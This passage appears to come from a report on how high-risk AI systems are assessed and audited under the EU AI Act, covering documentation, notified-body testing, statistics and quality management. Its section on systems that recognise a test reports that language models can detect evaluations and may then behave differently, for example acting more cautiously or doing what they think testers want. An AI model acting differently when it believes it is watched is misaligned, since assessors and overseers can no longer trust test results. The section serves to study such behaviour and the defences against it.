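Researchers have tried to make the files easier to write. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team documents its own part and refers to the others. The researchers filled in the templates for a set of skin-tone labels, a model that outlines people in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. A reader of the skin-tone file could easily find that most people in the dataset had light skin. The model's file recorded that it was less accurate for some body shapes. The error was small, but the researchers warned that it could grow as it passed through the rest of a system, so they recommended testing the whole system too.

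The study also included interviews with 15 people, mostly researchers and developers. Eight raised the problem of duplicated information, and seven feared that such comprehensive templates would overwhelm people working on a single task. Five found the templates easier to follow than existing ones. The interviews are useful evidence about workload, but the study did not test whether assessors make better decisions with the templates.

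Software can also check a file or help to draft it. *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) compared automated assessments of documentation with legal experts' opinions, using open-source high-risk systems as case studies. It found important problems with ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, which are now long out of date, and a moderate correlation between the experts' judgements and those of the tool DoXpert.

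Marino and colleagues found closer agreement between newer language models and human reviewers. They had a language model write 120 excerpts from technical documentation for fictional systems, including hiring tools, and made some of the systems breach the Act. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for compliance with one article. Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human score on all but 7 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the humans on 54% of the 120 excerpts.

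The human scores were an uncertain standard. Agreement between the experts was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15, which cover data and accuracy. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores on risk management were 1, 5 and 5. If the assessment of a file depends this much on who reads it, automating the reading will not make the assessment more reliable.

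### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The July amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees. Both categories also have financial limits. Firms that choose this option must use a form that the Commission will draw up, and notified bodies must accept it. The amended article sets no deadline for the form.

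The concession applies only to how firms present the information. The file must still contain every element of Annex IV and demonstrate compliance, so a notified body that has to accept the form can presumably still find the evidence in it inadequate. If the form has room for test results but not for the reasons behind a design choice, the assessor in the CV example will be missing the middle of the trail. A small medical device maker will also benefit less than a small CV-tool company, because its single file must also contain everything that medical device law requires.

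### Can a file show how a system behaves?

A common objection to documentation is that it records what developers intended but little about what the system does. The experiment by Marino and colleagues lends some support to this objection. Their experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5, although the systems did not exist. The experts knew the task and saw only excerpts, but the result suggests that a language model can write convincing documentation for a nonexistent system.

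Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires test logs and signed reports as well as descriptions. A provider can falsify these, but doing so is riskier than writing vaguely about good intentions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) treats documentation as a control that establishes accountability and traceability, and testing as the complementary source of empirical evidence. An assessor must identify the provider's claims from the file and then check them with independent tests.

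Providers can also generate part of the file from the system itself. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) turned the Act's requirements into 43 automatic checks that run as developers test and release software. The checks produce evidence sorted by article of the Act. Some change a demographic detail in the input and compare the outputs, much as one might submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. Paul and Nandy tried the method on an advisory chatbot and a content generator, and benchmarked it against a manual expert audit.

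This makes it harder for the file to stop matching the software, and it replaces words such as "appropriate" with numbers that an assessor can dispute. The provider still influences those numbers, because Paul and Nandy derive the robustness thresholds partly from the provider's own documented baseline. The checks also cover only the situations that someone thought to include. In the CV example, a provider that never considered age could test every new version and never discover the problem with older applicants.

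## Examining and testing an individual AI system

A notified body starts with the provider's technical documentation and can then check it. Under point 4 of Annex VII to the AI Act, it can access the provider's data and demand more tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. These rules apply to biometric systems that need a notified body, such as the stadium system, and most of them also apply to AI in Section A products. Providers that assess their own systems also have to work out what their test results prove.

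### What a notified body can demand

The stadium provider applies to a notified body of its choice and sends it the technical documentation. This application covers one AI system and is in addition to the application about the provider's quality management system.

The notified body reads the file first. The provider must then give it full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its task requires. This access can be remote. Developers use training data to teach the model, validation data to tune it, and test data to measure the result. For a face recognition system, for example, the notified body can check whether the same people appear in both the training and test data. Such an overlap would inflate the test score, because a model more easily recognises faces it was trained on.

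The notified body can also ask for further evidence or tests. For example, if the provider tested its cameras only in daylight, the notified body can ask for results from evening matches under floodlights. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". The annex sets no minimum number of tests and no criterion for being satisfied. A notified body that finds the provider's reports convincing can therefore approve a system without running it, while a stricter one might spend weeks testing the same system.

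The notified body gets access to the training and trained models only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity, found them insufficient, and made a reasoned request. This access includes the models' parameters (the numerical values they have learned) and is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

The notified body does not need the parameters for ordinary testing, since it can run its own photographs through the system and record the outputs. It might need them to look for behaviour that ordinary tests would probably miss, such as a response to one rare pattern. The annex does not define when other means of checking conformity are exhausted, so a provider could delay access to the parameters by repeatedly proposing another test. A provider that built its system on another company's model may not have the parameters to hand over.

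### Certificate, refusal and retraining

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate names the provider, identifies the system, and states the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. The certificate and its annexes must contain the information others need to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control the system in use. If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons.

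A stricter rule applies when the fault lies in the training data. The provider must retrain the system before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. If the stadium system had learned mostly from photographs of young men, the provider would have to find better data and retrain it. Adding a warning to the instructions or requiring a closer match before the system flags a woman would not be enough to get the certificate.

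Because the retraining rule depends on the quality of the training data and not directly on the system's results, a provider could have to retrain a system that had passed every performance test. This is defensible, because tests cover only some of the situations in which the system will be used, and poor data are a reason to expect problems in the others. But retraining a large model could be very expensive.

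### How much of the checking is testing?

The Act lists requirements without specifying how an assessor should check each one. Buscemi and colleagues, whose work on documentation and testing came up earlier, tried to fill this gap in December 2025. They divided the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 48 smaller ones and matched these with 66 verification activities. They labelled each activity either a test or a control, a label that covers checks on procedures and safeguards as well as documents. They also recorded whether it concerned data, the model, the final product or the organisation's processes. Counting the entries in their tables gives these totals:

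| What the activity concerns | Controls | Tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's processes only | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Processes, and also the system or its data | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| The system or its data only | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Total | 53 | 13 | 66 |

Four in five activities are controls, and more than two thirds concern the organisation's processes at least in part. Even the 13 tests include several that an assessor could complete by reading documents. For stress testing, the assessor checks whether the provider exposed the system to extreme loads. Another test checks whether the provider does red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a third checks that the provider encrypts its data.

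These totals count kinds of activity, not hours of work, and a single accuracy test may take longer than ten document checks. Some controls also require someone to use the system, for example to confirm that an operator can override it. Still, an assessor who worked through the list could gather a lot of evidence about the provider but little about how often the system is wrong.

The researchers' case study has the same gap. They applied the list to software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. Engineers had tested the software with heavy simulated traffic and artificial attacks. The researchers list the detection rate as evidence the file should contain, but they do not publish a figure for it.

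### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

When an assessor looks at test results, the verdict depends on choices the provider made before the test. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four: which measures to use, how to combine them, which data to test on, and what score is good enough. Article 15 requires accuracy, which the Commission's request for standards defines as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, a broader notion than the percentage of correct answers.

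The researchers' example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claimed to be 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate across the whole population. The table compares three invented tools, each tested on the same 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma. Recall is the share of melanomas that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

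| Tool | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | None to measure |
| B: flags many people | 90 | 900 | 90.9% | 90% | 9% |
| C: flags few people | 70 | 70 | 99.0% | 70% | 50% |

The useless tool A ties with tool C on accuracy and beats tool B. B has the best recall and C has the best precision. B and C could be the same model with different cut-offs, since most such tools calculate a score for each mole and flag those above a limit. Choosing between them requires deciding whether finding 20 more cancers is worth 830 more false alarms, which a statistician cannot settle alone.

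Combining the measures into one number still involves this decision but makes it harder to see. On the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, C scores 0.58 and B 0.17. On balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sick people and the share of healthy people classified correctly, B scores 90% and C 85%. A provider could report whichever number suits its product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting the separate measures so that an outsider can see the trade-off.

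The test data can change the result just as much. If half the people in the test had melanoma, tool B's precision would rise from 9% to 91% even though the tool was the same. Developers often have good reason to add cases of a rare disease, because they would otherwise have too few to measure recall. But they then have to recalculate precision for the population that will use the tool.

The test data also need to resemble future patients in several ways at once. A test set can contain the right proportion of women and the right proportion of Black patients but hardly any Black women, and its overall score would not show how the tool performs for them. The type of camera matters too. Developers should put all of a patient's photographs in either the training data or the test data, not both.

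The acceptable score depends on how the tool is used. A tool that replaces a dermatologist's yearly examination of high-risk patients should perform better than dermatologists. One that gives a general practitioner a second opinion might be useful with a lower score. The provider also has to decide how to account for uncertainty in the score. Tool B found 90 of 100 melanomas, but its true recall could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%. If the minimum is 85%, the tool passes when the provider uses the 90% estimate but fails when the provider uses the lower bound.

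The researchers expect the planned European standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave most of these choices to providers. If they are right, a notified body will have to judge whether a provider's reasons are good with few criteria in the standard for doing so.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the stadium system must miss fewer than 1% of the people on a watch list, and it recognises every listed person in the provider's test. How many people must the test include to show that the system meets the requirement?

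If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% once n exceeds ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, so the test needs 299 trials. If the system passes all 299, the provider can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

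For small failure rates, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Thirty such trials show only that the rate is below about 10%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%.

Manufacturers already use this method. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes its use for AI that inspects the highest-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, for defects. The paper gives 95% confidence and 99% reliability as typical values for high-risk inspections, which again require 299 trials. The Act does not set values for either.

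A failure rate of 1% may be far too high. If the system wrongly matches 1% of a stadium crowd of 50,000 to the watch list, guards will stop 500 innocent people at every game. To show that it wrongly matches fewer than one person in 10,000, or five per game, the provider would need about 30,000 trials without an error.

Testing groups separately multiplies the number of trials needed. If the notified body wants evidence of a failure rate below 1% for men and women in each of three age bands, the provider needs 299 trials for each of the six groups, or 1,794 trials. A single test of 299 people divided among the groups would give about 50 trials each, enough to show only that each group's failure rate is below about 6%.

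Requiring zero failures also makes it hard for good systems to pass. A system that averages one failure in 200 trials has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a system that averages one failure in 1,000 trials has only a 17% chance of passing all six group tests. The alternative is a larger test that allows some failures. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed per group from 299 to 473.

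Providers may prefer to assume that a system with no observed failures poses no risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that this would reward them for collecting less data, since they would find fewer failures if they tested less. Using an upper bound on the probability of harm removes this incentive, because the bound rises as the number of trials falls. The paper also points out that a probability depends on the event it describes. A tool that causes harm once in 10,000 uses will cause harm about every ten days if people use it 1,000 times a day.

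### When the numbers promise too much

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the provider uses 299 photographs of only 60 people, and the system tends to recognise either all of a person's photographs or none of them, the test has closer to 60 trials, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 5%. Hundreds of consecutive video frames may amount to only one trial.

The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will be used on. Testing volunteers who look straight into a camera gives the assessor little information about how often the system will fail on a crowd in the rain wearing caps and scarves. Testing more volunteers in the same way tightens the bound, but only on the failure rate under those test conditions.

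A provider can also run the test more than once. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 trials. If the provider repeats the test on 20 fresh samples, the system has about a 64% chance of passing at least once, and a report on that test alone would show no failures. The notified body can guard against this by asking for the logs of every test, or by running its own test on data the provider has never seen. Zanon Diaz and colleagues advise developers to lock away the final test data and never use them to choose or improve a model.

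They also recommend a trial period in which the AI runs on the real production line for two or three months but nobody sees its output. Human inspectors work as usual, and the developers compare the two sets of decisions afterwards. A hospital could do the same with a melanoma detector. The cases in such a trial are realistic, but few are rare ones. If 1% of patients have melanoma, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients to collect 299 melanomas, and it would have to follow up patients whom both the doctor and the AI had cleared.

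### Why one try per question is not enough

A system built on a large language model may give different answers when asked the same question more than once, whereas a conventional face matcher normally gives the same answer each time it compares the same two photographs. If the system's provider asks each question once and reports that it answered 97% correctly, customers could wrongly assume that it would answer the same 97% correctly every time.

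*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 sets of four similar questions, asking each question six times. Most people find the questions easy. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average they would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, with no mistakes in 16 answers, only an estimated 86% of the time.

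Small differences between models also became large on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on this measure.

Some of this drop is expected, since 16 answers give a model 16 chances to make a mistake. But the models did better than they would have if their mistakes were scattered at random. Gemini 4 Neon was right on 96.8% of single tries, so random mistakes would have left about 59% of its sets free of errors. It completed 86% without an error, because it tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly.

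An assessor learns more from asking many questions, even ones that differ only slightly, than from asking the same question many times. A model that failed one question in a set was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and among the 12 best models, most sets with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11 failures. An assessor who tested only one of those three would have missed the problem. For a CV-ranking tool, the equivalent would be to submit the same CV several times, then again with its sections in a different order.

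Settings also affect consistency. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the stricter measure when set to reason at length and 63.1% when set to reason briefly. Brief reasoning is usually cheaper, so a provider has an incentive to test the system with long reasoning and sell it with brief reasoning. The file and the certificate should therefore record the settings as well as the version.

These failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. People are not perfectly consistent either. Four people each answered the original question in every set, and 91% of their answers were correct, but they answered each question only once rather than 16 times in a row.

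### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. A developer can deliberately design a system to behave differently when tested, as in the diesel emissions case, where car software detected the official test. Advanced language models may behave differently without being programmed to, because they can often detect that they are being tested.

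*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models, and all three companies have since released stronger ones.

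Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to, but not whether a model considers the possibility unprompted or then behaves differently. The evidence on whether behaviour changes is mixed.

In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a test would make the model look safer than it is. But the model may have been more suspicious in obviously dangerous scenarios, where it would have been careful anyway. Suspicion also did not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct response, but it poured the liquid after deciding that the testers probably wanted it to.

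Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than such comparisons. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. In another experiment it reviews, researchers added remarks about being tested to the written reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, with at most a small effect on the models' answers. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can detect a test without stating this in its reasoning.

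*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured. A provider's file should therefore report separately how well the system recognises tests and whether recognising a test changes its behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Annex VII has no equivalent outcome. A notified body can ask for more evidence, but it must eventually issue or refuse the certificate. If it cannot tell whether the test results reflect real behaviour, it should presumably refuse, since the provider has to demonstrate conformity.

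Only some AI systems could recognise a test and behave differently during it. A face matcher or a melanoma detector cannot reason about why someone has shown it a picture. The risk is greater for a recruitment assistant built on a large language model, because it reads text that may reveal a test, such as 200 CVs identical except for the name. The provider normally assesses such a tool by internal control, so no notified body would be there to notice a change in behaviour.

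Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by using records of real work, or by running the system in the background alongside human staff. They can also examine the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A notified body could try this only with access to the model's internals, which Annex VII allows only as a last resort. If a system can recognise every test the notified body can devise, the condition for that access is arguably met.

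## Auditing the provider's quality management system

A test measures how one version of a system performs under certain conditions. The company behind the stadium system from the earlier sections will retrain its model, buy new photographs and release new versions, most of which nobody outside the company will test. Article 17 of the AI Act therefore requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, while under Annex VII a notified body audits it.

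The AI Act defines conformity assessment as covering only the requirements for the AI system itself. The quality management requirement, Article 17, is in a separate section on the duties of providers. A good quality management system can give an assessor reason to trust the evidence about an AI system, but under this definition it cannot by itself demonstrate that the AI system conforms.

### What Article 17 requires

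Article 17 lists thirteen elements, which Smith summarises in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the related standard. The table sorts the elements into nine groups and gives an example of what an auditor of the stadium provider could ask to see.

| Group | What the provider must have | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A plan for complying with the Act, including which standards to apply and how to manage modifications | The reasons for following one standard and not another |
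| Design control | Procedures for designing the system, verifying the design and controlling quality during development | The review of a decision to support a new camera |
| Testing | Tests before, during and after development, with a set frequency | Test reports for the last three versions |
| Data | Procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering, storing and retaining data | The origin of one batch of photographs |
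| Risk | The risk management system required by Article 9 | The decision to accept a certain rate of false matches |
| Monitoring | A system for monitoring performance after sale | False alarms that stadiums reported, and the provider's response |
| Incidents | A procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities | The handling of a complaint about a wrongful detention |
| Suppliers | Management of resources, including security of supply, and communication with suppliers of data | The plan for losing access to a supplier's model |
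| Accountability | Defined responsibilities for managers and staff, with procedures for keeping records and dealing with authorities and customers | The name of the person who can stop a release |

Article 17 does not set an acceptable error rate or say how often to test. A provider could write undemanding procedures and follow them perfectly, for example by testing a model once a year while retraining it every week. An auditor can still object, because the article requires a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, and a yearly test would miss most of the versions on sale. But with no legal figure to cite, the auditor has to argue that the procedures are inadequate.

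Providers that already have a quality management system under another EU product law can build the elements required by Article 17 into it. Banks that comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law satisfy all of Article 17 except the elements on risk, monitoring and incidents. An assessment of a bank's credit-scoring tool may therefore rely on governance rules that legislators wrote for banking without mentioning model training.

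### The audit under Annex VII

The provider first applies to a notified body. It submits the documents that describe its quality management system and explains how it keeps that system effective. It must also list every AI system that the quality management system covers and supply the technical documentation for each.

An AI provider with forty systems under one quality management system has to submit a file for each of them, whereas a maker of forty pumps under module H may have to submit a file for only one. The notified body does not approve the individual systems at this stage, but it can use these files to compare the provider's procedures with what its teams produced.

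The notified body then reviews the documents and examines how the company works. Annex VII does not divide this work into stages, but the notified body will probably do so, much as certification bodies usually do when they audit companies against international standards. In stage 1, certification bodies read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they check whether its staff follow the procedures. How long such an audit takes depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the management system, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

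Under module H, auditors must visit the manufacturer's premises before approving its quality system. Annex VII mentions access to premises only in point 5, on surveillance after approval. That point requires the provider to give the notified body access "for assessment purposes" to the places where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and the quoted phrase could reasonably cover the first audit too. A visit to an AI company's offices may be less useful than access to its code repository and training logs, which the notified body can ask for because the provider must share all necessary information.

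The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives the provider its conclusions and reasons. Even with this approval, the provider cannot sell the stadium system without the technical documentation certificate described in the previous section.

After approval, the provider must tell the notified body about any change it plans to make to the quality management system or to the list of AI systems covered. For example, a provider that wants to add an emotion-recognition tool must give notice even if none of its procedures change. The notified body then decides whether the quality management system still meets the requirements or needs a new assessment.

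The notified body also carries out periodic surveillance audits and gives the provider a report on each. Annex VII sets no frequency for these audits. Bodies that certify companies against ISO standards normally audit them at least once a year. During a surveillance audit, the notified body may run extra tests, but only on systems for which it or another body has issued a technical documentation certificate. If the stadium company also sells a CV tool that it assessed by internal control, the auditors may have that tool's file but cannot test it under this point.

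Unlike module H, Annex VII does not mention unannounced visits. This omission is surprising because a company with time to prepare can hide a great deal, as the French breast implant case in the next section shows.

### Following one fault through an audit

*prEN 18286* (2025), CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on quality management for AI, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively. A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement.

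The stadium provider's own procedure requires three records for every retraining run: an approved change request, a description of the data and a test report. To check whether the engineers follow it, an auditor could pick a dozen change requests and see whether each has a data description and a test report. This would show her whether the paperwork is complete for documented runs, but it could not reveal undocumented ones.

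She therefore starts from the logs of the company's computing cluster, which record every training job automatically. They show 60 retraining runs in the past year. She picks 12 at random, looks for the matching records, and finds none for a run on 14 March.

She was fairly lucky to find it. If 3 of the 60 runs had no records, the chance that a random sample of 12 would miss all three is (48 × 47 × 46) / (60 × 59 × 58), or about 51%, so she had a 49% chance of finding at least one. She would have needed to check 38 runs to raise that chance to 95%. If only one run had been undocumented, a sample of 12 would have had a 20% chance of including it. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that a fault is absent, but better evidence that it is uncommon.

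Auditors often choose some records for their importance rather than at random. Runs just before a release or a big match deserve attention because staff under pressure are more likely to skip steps. Auditors find more faults this way, but they cannot use such a sample to estimate how common faults are.

The auditor must then decide how serious the finding is. The AI Act does not define grades of seriousness. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, classifies a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can together amount to a major one.

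The model went live in two stadiums. If the engineers had run an experiment on 14 March and discarded the model, the finding would probably be minor.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The provider's procedure requires three records for each retraining run |
| Evidence | The computing logs show a run on 14 March that added 40,000 photographs, with none of the three records. Its model went live in two stadiums as version 4.2 |
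| Grade | Major, because an untested version reached customers |
| Correction | The provider returns both stadiums to version 4.1 and tests version 4.2 |
| Extent | The provider checks the other 48 runs and finds two more without records |
| Cause | The software that starts training runs did not ask for a change request |
| Corrective action | The software now refuses to start a run without an approved change request |
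| Check before closing | The auditor tries to start a run without one, and three months later samples ten new runs |

The correction deals with version 4.2, while the corrective action is meant to prevent another undocumented run. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a nonconformity and preventing it from happening again. Blaming a careless engineer and sending everyone a reminder would not meet this definition, because the software would still allow the same mistake.

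Under the ISO rules, a certification body must verify that a company has corrected any major nonconformity before granting a certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. The AI Act leaves the notified body more discretion. Article 45 requires the body to tell the authorities if it restricts, suspends or withdraws a quality system approval, which implies that it has the power to do so. However, the rule in Article 44 on when to use these powers refers only to AI systems that no longer meet the requirements. A notified body will therefore have to work out its own policy for cases where the AI system meets the requirements but the provider's quality management is poor.

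The audit also does not establish the most important fact about version 4.2, which is whether the extra photographs improved the system or made it worse at recognising some groups. The missing paperwork does not show which happened. The auditor could use the power to run additional tests to find out, provided the certificate covers version 4.2. If the change could affect compliance, the notified body must assess it in any case.

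### EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standardisation bodies, wrote a European standard for this part of the Act, EN 18286, at the Commission's request. They opened the draft for comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard's catalogue page, records that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The citation gives providers that follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 it covers.

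In ordinary business, quality includes giving customers what they want. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines quality as the characteristics of an object that fulfil regulatory requirements, which include at least those of the AI Act. Smith notes that this surprises people who have not worked with regulatory quality systems. An employer may be delighted with a CV tool that cuts 2,000 applications to 20 in a minute, but under the draft's definition the tool lacks quality if the provider ignored the risk that it discriminates.

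The draft also ties the quality management system to particular products. A provider sets the scope by listing the AI systems covered and defining boundaries that take account of their intended purposes and the legal requirements. For each applicable requirement, the provider must then choose whether to show compliance through a harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors relies on a solution it developed itself after an in-depth risk assessment.

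For now, most providers, like the fall detector maker, will have to choose their own solutions, because most of the other harmonised standards are still missing. An auditor can use EN 18286 to check that the provider has chosen a solution and documented it. To judge whether the solution is good enough, the auditor needs knowledge of the system that a quality management standard cannot provide.

The published standard also covers suppliers, changes to AI systems, serious incidents and nonconformities, according to the British edition's catalogue page, BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). It includes environmental sustainability and consultation on fundamental rights, which are not in Article 17's list. The 2025 draft suggests that a provider could check its controls on risks to fundamental rights by consulting people the system may affect, testing the system in real conditions, asking independent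 experts to review it, or consulting the bodies that enforce those rights. These are suggestions, so a provider could follow the draft without consulting anyone the system may affect.

### Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate count?

Many companies already hold certificates for other management standards. ISO 9001 is the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI.

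| | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Any organisation | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Main aim | Products that consistently meet customers' expectations and the law | Responsible development and use of AI | Compliance with the AI Act |
| What the organisation manages | Its products and services | Its activities involving AI | A defined set of AI systems |
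| Written for Article 17 | No | No | Yes |

BSI, which sells standards and certifies companies, is among those that see value in an existing certificate. It says a company with ISO/IEC 42001 in place can use the mapping between its management system and its duties under the Act. A certified company should already have assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, carried out internal audits and kept records, and a notified body can read those records instead of asking the company to start again. BSI does not call the certificate proof of conformity.

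The AI Office is more sceptical. Smith reports that the Office said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act, which is why the European bodies wrote EN 18286. Smith also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select the controls it considers relevant from a list. A harmonised standard cannot leave such arbitrary choices to the provider, because a provider that follows it benefits from a legal presumption.

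The AIQI Consortium, a group that works on AI quality, describes two features of certification that should also make an assessor cautious. First, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover a single department, so the stadium company could hold one for its research laboratory that doesn't cover the engineers who train the face recognition model. Second, a new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show suitable procedures and policies. Such a company would have few completed projects, and possibly no finished system, for an auditor to examine.

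An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful evidence that an outside auditor once found certain procedures in place within a stated scope, which a notified body should read first. The certificate gives hardly any information about whether a particular face matcher or CV tool meets the Act's requirements, and even a company that only uses other firms' AI can hold one.

The name EN ISO/IEC 42001 may also mislead buyers. European standardisers adopted the international text under that name in 2026, and Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), lists its national edition as valid from 1 April. The "EN" prefix means only that the text is a European standard, not that it is a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

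ISO 9001 is further from the Act because it is not about AI, but its requirements are still relevant to how a company is run. iTeh's *Quality management systems*, a catalogue page for the final draft of the next edition, lists requirements such as accountability of top managers and a culture of quality and ethical behaviour. These could help a provider build the accountability part of the system that Article 17 requires, but they do not cover checking training data for bias.

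### Smaller providers

Article 17(2) makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, but every provider must still meet the degree of rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. In a company of five people, for example, one person can approve each retraining run without a committee, but someone must record the decision.

The 2024 Act let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, comply with some elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. The July 2026 amendment extended the relief. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary from a European partnership on transport technology, lists streamlined quality management requirements among the amendment's measures for small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps. Small mid-caps can be fairly large, since Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into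 force* gives their financial limit as either €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of €129 million.

How much relief these firms get will depend on guidance. A planning document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange information, includes guidelines on which elements of the quality management system they may simplify. EN 18286 offers less help. Smith says its drafters tried to avoid requirements unsuitable for small firms but wrote no separate rules based on company size.

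Some simplifications would weaken the evidence more than others. A small provider can safely merge ten procedures into one short document. Letting the same engineer choose the training data, run the tests and approve the release is riskier, because nobody else would notice a mistake in the engineer's favour. A firm of 700 people should be able to divide these tasks, but a company of three may not. The smaller company would do better to spend money on an outside reviewer for each release than on a longer manual.

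### Do certified companies make better products?

The case for auditing companies rests on the assumption that good procedures lead to good products. Most of the large studies relevant to this assumption are about ISO 9001 or its predecessors, and they measure the company's business performance more often than the quality of its products.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), one of the best-known studies of ISO 9001, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates among the adopters' workers fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

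These results suggest that the adopters were well-run companies, or became so. They are weaker evidence of the standard's effect, since matching can only account for differences the researchers could measure. For example, ambitious managers may both seek certification and make their company grow. The injuries also happened to the companies' own workers, so the study does not show whether customers got safer products.

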